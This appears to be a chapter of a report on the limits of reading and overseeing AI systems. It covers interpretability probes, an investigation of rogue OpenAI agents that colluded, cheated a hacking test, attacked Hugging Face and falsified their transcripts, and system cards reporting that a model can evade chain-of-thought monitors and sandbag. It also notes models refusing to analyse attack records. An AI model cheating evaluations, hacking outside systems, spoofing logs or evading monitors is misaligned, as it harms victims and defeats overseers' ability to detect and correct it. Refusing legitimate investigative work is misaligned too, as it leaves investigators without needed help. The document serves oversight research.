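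*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such translators use the activity itself or simply guess from the surrounding text. Sceptics reasonably suspect guessing, because the translators begin their training on summaries of the text that precedes each token. The test used four models, each retrained in three ways to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. They differed according to the secret even though all three versions of a model had received the same user message, so the translators must have used the activity itself.

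If the positions were independent, reading ten of them would reveal the word 78% to 96% of the time. Neighbouring positions probably resemble one another, so the real chance is likely lower. An overseer who does not know the secret must also notice which of the many words in the descriptions matters.

The amount of text can also be a problem. If each description is 50 words long, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 500,000 words. Reading them would take about 35 hours, compared with about half an hour for the transcript itself. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports work on describing the average activity over a stretch of text instead. One description per 100 tokens would cut the reading to about 21 minutes, but a thought that appears at only one token might be lost in the average. The same researchers also trained translators to make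 fewer unsupported claims.

Another language model can read the descriptions instead of a person, which removes most of the reading burden but adds a second model that may misinterpret them. Other methods produce less to read. An "activation oracle" answers a specific question about a model's activity, so the overseer reads only the answer. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report improving it in *Circuits Updates*. These methods indicate what a model represents at some point, but none traces the path from there to the model's answer, as an attribution graph is meant to.

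### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, the Anthropic team behind attribution graphs announced that fully explaining models was no longer its main focus. The team had historically tried to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together, but over the past year it had moved towards research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

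One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, as Anthropic also found with Claude Mythos 5.2. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

The team had also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translation into text was proving practical. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

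These decisions reflect a judgment that overseers need help before a complete account is likely to be available. They do not prove that one is impossible.

### Probes that answer one question

Oversight may not need a complete account anyway. A tax inspector can check one suspicious deduction without understanding the whole company, and a probe does something similar for a model. It is a simple detector trained on internal activity, for example on recordings made while a model answers some questions honestly and others deceptively. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

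score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The calculation takes so little compute that a company could run it on every token of every transcript. People need to look only at the alarms and don't have to read a diagram.

A narrow detector might reveal a lot, as an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and not to disclose this. One feature that represented these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. A detector that monitored only this feature would have exposed the model's focus on these biases.

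The detector would have raised the same alarm in both of the following cases, without showing how much the preoccupation affected each answer. In the first, the model sometimes added an unrequested rhyme about its own poem, which one of the biases favoured. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of starting such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In the second, someone asked for the best ingredient for soup and the model answered "Chocolate", which another bias favoured. The graph showed that this answer came mostly from a separate habit of recommending chocolate in recipes. The bias features still contributed, since reversing their effect changed the answer to "vegetables", but removing them would have left the habit in place.

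A larger limitation of probes is that someone must first decide what to look for. When Anthropic's researchers studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they set out to show that it did not plan ahead, but the graphs showed features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before the model began the second line. Researchers can now build a probe for planned rhymes, but they would have had little reason to do so before. Lindsey and colleagues expect finding the right hypothesis to be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable. Overseers could use a small number of graphs or text descriptions to discover what to look for, then run probes for it on every transcript. They would still miss any kind of misconduct that nobody had thought of and that had not appeared in the few cases they studied closely.

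## The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

A probe can search every transcript for a kind of misconduct that someone has already thought of. But after a serious incident, investigators first have to find out what happened, which requires a person or a machine to read the record.

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Perhaps a third of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and began looking for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn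 how the scorer worked. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI then invited three outside investigators to examine how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also describes how they read the record and the problems they had in doing so.

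### One transcript in six days

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, but OpenAI withheld the exact figures as commercially sensitive. Two million tokens is therefore a cautious guess at the average. At the reading speed used earlier, one person needs 17.5 six-hour days for a transcript of that length, so

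1,300 transcripts × 17.5 days = 22,750 days ≈ 91 working years.

Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 68 years. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. If they had each read for six hours a day, they would have finished about one transcript between them.

Hiring more readers would have been difficult. To finish reading in a month, OpenAI would have had to show its unredacted transcripts to nearly 1,100 people. Someone would then have had to combine their notes, because each transcript shows only one agent's part in projects that involved hundreds of agents.

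The messages were much shorter. About 63,000 of them were not files, and if these averaged 20 words, three people could have read them all in five days. But the agents wrote in strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding transcripts. For about two weeks, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a term in many messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

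OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 of free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. It also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher limit, the model could in principle read all the transcripts in six and a half minutes.

### How the AI analysts worked

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI analysts, agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol that often managed large teams of other agents. Their main method was a sweep, a search of every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. They ran twelve sweeps on the full set of transcripts. Each had four steps:

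1. The model read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour.
2. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An AI analyst read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions.
4. The investigators read these write-ups and checked some of the excerpts themselves.

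They also read many of the messages and some randomly chosen passages from transcripts, but most of the excerpts they saw had been through at least two rounds of machine selection.

The analysts were an excellent filter by Simon's rule. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained nearly two billion words. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, or about 400,000 words at 400 words a page, which is roughly one word for every 5,000 they read. One person would still need almost five days to read the analysts' output, and the investigators also had to plan the sweeps, interview nine OpenAI researchers and start writing.

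The investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. Two of these covered the agents' joint projects and the structure of their teams. The third covered attempts to evade security checks, so for that topic the investigators used examples from an earlier sweep of about 285 transcripts instead. Reading capacity was clearly a limit, because the analysis existed and concerned questions they had agreed to answer.

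Wijk and colleagues found the write-ups hard to understand as well as long, and complained that they often failed to highlight the most important findings. Giving the analysts better instructions helped somewhat. A strict page limit might have helped more, but the analysts would then have had to judge what was important, which they did poorly.

### Testing for missing transcripts

OpenAI's staff chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. To find out how much of the activity these covered, the investigators took 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst look for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered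 about 30% of the activity.

OpenAI responded by sharing nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected them with a simple search for any agent that used the main message board during the attack period. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analyst found the exact action behind 93, probably identified the right agent for six more, and could not trace the remaining one.

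The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly more confident than the sample justifies, since finding one untraced message in 100 is consistent with a true untraced share of up to about 5%. Random sampling still worked very well. By checking a hundred short messages, the investigators learned that most of the evidence was missing, which they could not have learned by reading the first 285 transcripts more closely.

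However, the test would miss any agent that communicated only outside the main message board, because both the messages and the new transcripts came from searches based on that board. Keyword filters in lawsuits have the same weakness. The investigators did find agents exchanging information elsewhere, including on outside websites, but judged this to be a small minority of the agents' communication.

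### What the analysts got wrong

Some of the analysts' errors were simple. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched for anything interesting and made many claims that failed when the investigators checked them, though it also found real examples of conflict between agents.

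Other errors were in what the investigators thought to look for. Their first search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They discovered the falsification only through follow-up work on their third visit, and then ran a sweep for it. That sweep also missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review it, that analyst thought the write-up might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

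A second analysis is worth much less when it comes from the same model. Suppose each analyst misses 20% of deceptive acts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of the acts (0.2 × 0.2), but if they share the same bias, both may miss the same 20%.

The investigators also had no real protection against an analyst that lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was helping to investigate other copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading the transcripts might make an analyst more inclined to cooperate with the agents in them. They did not catch any analyst lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

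Models from other companies might have been less biased, but some refuse this kind of work. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face asked two Anthropic models to analyse its records of the attack, and both refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The METR and Redwood investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. A downloadable model running on OpenAI's own computers could have provided a second opinion without any transcript going to a competitor.

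The analysts did better where the investigators could check their answers. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so an AI-written program estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking the clock. To test it, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and compared it with the program's estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The test favoured stretches with many clues, and the worst estimate was about nine hours out. Still, the investigators could measure how often the method failed, and they had no similar way to measure whether a summary was fair.

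### Could people have done it better?

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports. They also think the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. The reading estimate strongly supports the second claim. Even if the average transcript were only 200,000 tokens, a tenth of the assumed length, one person would need nine years to read them all.

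The AI-assisted reading also corrected a mistake. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The transcripts showed that the agents could already produce the answers and were looking for a way to make their cheating look legitimate. A company that believed the early accounts might respond by guarding its answers better, which would not remove the agents' main reason for attacking.

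*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), a technology column, treats the incident as a real-world test of using AI against rogue AI and concludes that the idea "came up short". This seems too harsh on the investigation, which took six days to reconstruct most of a week's activity by 1,200 agents. But the column's pessimism is more reasonable for a future case in which the analysts have something to hide.

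### Trusting analysis that nobody can fully check

The investigators write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this dependence could weaken the investigation. The investigators study AI misconduct for a living and distrusted the model from the start, so if they had to accept claims they couldn't verify, less expert overseers would probably accept more.

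But this is testimony, and it does not show how many false claims they accepted. Experiments on related tasks suggest that people judge their own checking poorly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who used a better display of an agent's work felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate. People can also trust a machine too little. In the test on the Mallinckrodt archive, human reviewers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so letting them overrule the software would have lowered its recall. Neither experiment involved anything as large as 1,300 transcripts.

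Researchers could directly test whether lack of time is the investigators' main problem by planting errors in AI-written reports. Suppose they add 20 false findings, and a team of investigators accepts 12. A second team could then review the same reports with twice as much time. If it accepts only four, time was the main problem. If it also accepts 12, more hours will not help much, and the investigators need a better way of checking.

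How much deference to the analysts matters depends on how easily a person can check their claims. When an analyst reports that an agent used a stolen password, it can cite the passage, which a person can check in minutes. A report that something never happened is much harder to check. The investigators' sweeps found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating, but none that did so. They also found only weak evidence that agents had tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated systems. Both findings could be right, but they depend on the analysts having missed nothing important in 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say that the sweeps cannot rule out a few much more serious cases of deception.

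### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have displayed "REAL" and then caused a pause, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause.

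Every case the investigators found was a small trial like this and easy to recognise. The agents also had to set up the trick through actions recorded in the transcript, and a sweep found no agent trying to disguise its written reasoning. More reading would therefore probably uncover more such cases, but it would not expose a falsification good enough to keep the whole transcript consistent. Wijk and colleagues doubt that any agent managed this, because they would expect to have seen some moderately good attempts as well. Their argument is reasonable, though their search also missed some crude attempts.

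Some records were lost. The agents' computer environments occasionally reset and wiped the latest part of a transcript. The investigators estimate that these resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the message board. An earlier group of agents had also used a message board in June. Their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July, which erased their messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

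The surviving messages may not be intact either. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

To settle such doubts, overseers need a record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's analysis identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Investigators could check these actions against the transcripts, and an action with no matching entry would suggest that the entry was missing or falsified. Olken's road samples in Indonesia served the same purpose. The investigators made one small comparison of this kind and found that the transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when it had shut the agents out.

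### Reading or access?

Critics of the investigation have mostly blamed OpenAI's terms. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence it supplied came from the last week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had responded.

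OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment beyond free use of the model. They stand by their findings, but admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

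The three visits are a rough test of whether reading or access mattered more. Each brought important discoveries, and the investigators credit much of the progress on the third to having nearly all the transcripts. But each visit was also longer than the last and let them run their AI analysts faster, so the effects are hard to separate. Access was probably the tighter limit at first, when the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. The unread sweeps suggest that reading became the tighter limit for questions within the agreed scope once OpenAI had supplied the rest.

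The answer also differs from one question to another:

| Question | What the investigators lacked |
|---|---|
| How did the agents organise their work? | Time to read the analysis they already had |
| What did agents do before 7 July and after 13 July? | Almost all the records |
| Would the main model do something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the model |
| How did training lead to this behaviour? | Training data, and permission to investigate |
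| Did OpenAI miss earlier warnings? | Permission to investigate |
| Did any agent falsify its transcript without trace? | An independent record of its actions |

More reading capacity would have helped substantially only with the first question. The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

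OpenAI's terms also set the number of days. Before the investigation, METR had proposed that outsiders should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and it acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months. In six months, three people would have about 375 working days in total, enough to read only 21 transcripts of two million tokens. In the same time, they could spend an hour checking each of about 2,250 claims by the AI analysts. Extra time would therefore be far more useful for checking the AI analysts' claims than for reading the transcripts in their place.

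To OpenAI's credit, it invited the investigators back twice, gave them unredacted transcripts and let them talk to its researchers. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent. Critics reply that a precedent based on goodwill can end whenever the company wishes. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects trade secrets as a reason to limit access, since outsiders can inspect nuclear and aviation systems whose makers also have secrets to protect. A federal body would solve much of the access problem, but it would face the same 91 years of reading and so would need AI analysts it could trust.

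OpenAI might have prevented the attack with far less reading than the investigation required. One agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and a monitor that read the agents' reasoning would probably have flagged this on the first night. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, and that the company has since begun examining agents' reasoning much more closely. But lack of reading was not the only failure. According to Jackson and Ford, an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using a message board in late May. After the outage in July, OpenAI fixed one weakness, replaced the system and approved new tests on 7 July. By the following evening, agents had set up new message boards. At least some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but outsiders could not ask how they responded, because that was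 outside the investigation's scope.

The strongest evidence that access mattered came a week after the report. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German website for programmers, using it as a message board to share ways to cheat. The agents had been active in May, doing what *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as ordinary web searches. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

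The METR and Redwood investigators could not have found the wiki edits in their 1,300 transcripts, however carefully they read them, and not knowing about the edits may have affected their conclusions. They had noticed that agents began their messages with "zz" and suggested that this made the messages easier to find in a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. Mowshowitz argues that the habit came from the wiki. He also infers from visits to the site that OpenAI knew about the activity before the attack on Hugging Face, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, says only that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, who had no access to OpenAI's systems, found the edits in late August by searching the public web for signs of unauthorised agents.

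## System cards and outside audits of AI companies

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read OpenAI's records because the company invited them. Other outsiders depend mainly on what AI companies publish, especially system cards. Developers release these reports with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, and some are now as long as a book.

### How long the cards are

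Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages. The cards for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 reportedly have 77 and 26 pages. The table shows how long an average reader, at 238 words a minute, would need to read each card. The word count for GPT-6 Astra comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares these reports, and the other word counts are rough estimates.

| System card | Pages | Words | Time to read once |
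|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 319 | 90,000 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 210 | 60,000 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | more than 70 | 28,000 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | 77 | 22,000 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Gemini 3 | 26 | 7,000 | 30 minutes |

System cards do not always get longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is about a third shorter than the one for Fable 5, released less than three months earlier, but it also seems to cover less. The Fable 5 card's table of contents lists three sections on monitoring the model's chain of thought: how well the model can control what it writes there, how it did on a set of monitorability tests, and what the UK AI Security Institute found. The Fable 5.1 card's table of contents lists only the first.

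New cards also come out often. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. With the other models that Free Systems lists, that makes seven releases in 21 weeks, or about 15 a year. OpenAI released seven models between November 2025 and September 2026. Suppose a regulator follows both companies and Google for a year, with 15 cards from Anthropic as long as the one for Fable 5.1, seven from OpenAI as long as Astra's, and four from Google as long as Gemini 3's:

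(15 × 60,000) + (7 × 28,000) + (4 × 7,000) ≈ 1.12 million words ≈ 79 hours.

That is about 13 six-hour days, or 18 if all of Anthropic's cards were as long as Fable 5's. The regulator would also need to read other documents, such as the risk report that Anthropic cites to explain its rating of Fable 5.1. One full-time official could still read everything with most of the year left, which would be impossible with the transcripts of even one large incident.

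Checking the contents would take much longer. If the official picked ten results from each of the 26 cards and spent half a day questioning each result, the work would take 130 days. The official would also need to understand the tests and have access to the models. So reading capacity is probably not what limits a regulator. It matters more for legislators, journalists and customers, who have other things to do.

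### Reading for what is new

Little systematic evidence exists about who reads system cards. One reader is Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most of the important ones on his blog. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) calls his reviews unparalleled and often book-length, and takes the effort they require as a sign of how hard the cards have become to interpret.

Even Mowshowitz does not give every page the same attention. He says he has reviewed so many cards that he concentrates on what is new (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). He also says he tried to skip the many parts of a card that have to be there in case something goes wrong but look exactly as expected (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Another review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that a reader of a 319-page card has to accept some parts and move on.

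A reader who looks for changes is much less likely to repeat the mistake of the investors in *Lazy Prices*. Mowshowitz also uses evidence from outside the card. He disputes Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy risks, partly because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Someone who read only the card might not have known about this estimate.

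The method is weak at detecting gradual change. If a risk grows by 5% with each release, no single card shows much change, but after 15 releases the risk has doubled. Mowshowitz sees this problem in the biological tests, where each model scores a little higher and Anthropic decides each time that the score is not yet high enough to matter. He is not convinced that Anthropic's method will detect when it is high enough.

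A reader who skips ahead must also trust the summary. When Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June, it rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the detailed section. It corrected the summary 16 days later. In September, it raised the rating to "low" for Fable 5.1. Anyone who compared the original summary with the new one would have seen "low" in both and might have concluded that nothing had changed, although Anthropic explained in the new summary that the rating had gone up.

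### Patrols and alarms

Mowshowitz does this reading voluntarily, not at a government's request. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress relies heavily on people like him. In what they called "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of government agencies' actions for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to notice violations and complain, and acts when they do.

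McCubbins and Schwartz thought that members of Congress had good reasons to prefer alarms. With patrols, Congress spends much of its time on conduct that no voter minds, and it misses many of the violations that matter to voters because it can look at only a sample. With alarms, the people who care most do the searching and pay most of the cost. Congress could therefore appear to neglect oversight while getting a good deal of it.

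Brazil's audit lottery was a form of oversight by patrol, as is a monitor that reads transcripts. System cards mostly support oversight by alarm, since a company publishes the card and waits to see whether anyone objects. Alarms work only if someone outside the organization can notice the problem. A farmer knows when an agency has refused a payment, but nobody outside an AI company can tell from experience that its model conceals its reasoning in certain tests, so the alarm depends on the company reporting the result.

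### How one finding reached the Senate

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The card's chapter on monitorability takes up about 28 pages. OpenAI also gave the chapter's main finding as the fifth of seven points at the start of the card, and repeated it in its *Safety overview* (2026), a separate summary that takes a few minutes to read.

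Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) covered the finding the next day. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking why the company had released a model that was harder to monitor weeks after losing control of its agents. Senator Chris Van Hollen sent another letter on 10 September. According to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a Chinese news report, he asked what risk standard Astra had met and told OpenAI to withdraw the model if it could not show that people could monitor it safely.

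The finding took six days to get from a long technical document to a formal letter from a senator. Blumenthal's footnotes suggest that it reached his office through the social network X. For the monitorability finding and the warnings about it, they link to posts there by AI safety researchers and never to the system card. His staff may have read the card too, but they could have written the letter without opening it. The timing also helped, because most of the letter concerns the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki, and without them a drop in monitorability might have attracted much less interest.

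OpenAI explained that its findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Senator Blumenthal wrote in his letter that OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring", which mistakes a greater ability for a greater inclination. His concern is still legitimate, because a model that can hide misconduct is harder to oversee whether or not it currently tends to do so. But when a senator asks about inclination instead of ability, the company can more easily give a reassuring answer.

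Specialists disagreed as well. TNW (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Researchers on both sides had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to protect monitorability.

OpenAI did not withdraw Astra. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz says is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. People had read the finding, and the senators had broadly understood it, but neither group could order a company to do anything, so more readers would probably not have changed the outcome.

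### Five indicators out of 21

A regulator would struggle to track monitorability over time using current system cards, because each company measures it differently. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that all developers report the same five indicators. They started with 21 candidates and scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a tested method existed, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely they were to agree to publish it.

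| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access | The model's raw reasoning and relevant details of its design, to approved outsiders |
| Naturalness | Average legibility of the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests of whether the reasoning matches the model's computation |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
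| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with the actions alone |

A monitor's detection rate and the improvement it gets from reading the model's reasoning are more useful together than apart. Suppose monitors that read both reasoning and actions catch 85% of harmful behaviour in each of two models. A monitor that sees only actions catches 60% in the first model and 80% in the second, so reading the reasoning adds 25 percentage points for the first but only five for the second. The first model's overseers would therefore lose far more if its reasoning became unreadable.

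Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. None of the companies reported all five indicators, but each indicator appeared in at least one company's publications. That is good evidence that companies could publish the full set, but weaker evidence that the results would be comparable. Davies and Bearman complain that companies use different tests, but they don't prescribe any because they want developers to use the best available method and fear that a fixed test would be easier to game. A regulator with five numbers from each company would therefore not know whether a legibility score of 3.1 at one meant the same as 3.1 at another. Davies and Bearman do suggest a shared set of threats for detection.

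The indicators also don't measure whether a monitor reads all the relevant activity, which Davies and Bearman put outside the scope of their proposal. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models could have scored well on all five indicators while no monitor was reading the reasoning of the agents that mattered. It would be easy to add a sixth figure, the share of a company's agent activity that its monitors read.

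### Trading cards and AI summaries

Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and condensed the most useful parts into cards the size of a Pokémon card. The Free Systems website now has 28 of these small cards. Astra's card begins with a capability score of 99 and results on tests of reasoning and advanced mathematics.

The designers acknowledge that companies run different tests, or the same test with different settings, and that the best models now score so close to the maximum on some tests that the differences mean little. Some important properties, such as whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, are hard to put into a number. A trading card, like a restaurant's letter grade, can be no better than the measurements behind it. It may be more useful for showing gaps, since a reader can see at once that one company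 has published a result and another has not.

AI summaries can be as long or short as the reader wants, but they may drop the qualifications that a safety result depends on. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as a claim that a treatment works when the researchers had reported only that it worked for the patients they studied. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

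All ten models are now out of date, and the best current ones may well do better, but the newer models in the study tended to be less accurate in this respect than the older ones. The same mistake would matter in a summary of a system card. OpenAI wrote that Astra can *sometimes* evade monitors *when asked* to perform *certain* sabotage tasks. A summary that reads "Astra evades monitors" would overstate the finding by dropping all three qualifiers. People make this kind of mistake too, as Blumenthal's letter shows.

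A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring every sentence of a summary to come with the passage it relies on. An official could then check 20 important sentences in an hour or two, instead of reading 90,000 words. This would reveal exaggerations, but not findings the summary left out.

### Why keep the full report

A system card is worth writing even if few people read it from beginning to end, partly because experts can use the sections they need. A biologist can turn to the chapter on biological weapons and ignore the tests of office work. Davies and Bearman could carry out their audit only because the companies had published details that most readers skip. If OpenAI had published only its seven points, researchers would have known that monitorability had fallen but not how OpenAI had measured it.

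Shortening can also remove a caution. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. The card's opening now mentions limitations that arise because the model may recognise a test. The corresponding paragraph in the separate overview reports the same good results but doesn't mention these limitations.

The other reason, which Mowshowitz mentions, is that something may go wrong. A card can then serve as evidence, as a company filing can, for example of whether the developer had seen a warning in its tests. But companies revise cards after publication. OpenAI changed Astra's several times in September, correcting some health results and removing a chart it thought confusing. It listed these changes, which is good practice, but investigators would also need the earlier versions.

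None of this justifies unlimited length, since AI developers have the same reasons as other companies to include too much or to bury an awkward result. The sensible compromise is to keep the full card and require a short, standardized section at the front listing the results that got worse since the last model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A system card contains only what its developer chose to test and report, so Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with evaluators who work inside the companies. Two companies have recently begun to admit such evaluators.

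In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic compared them to examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research groups Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

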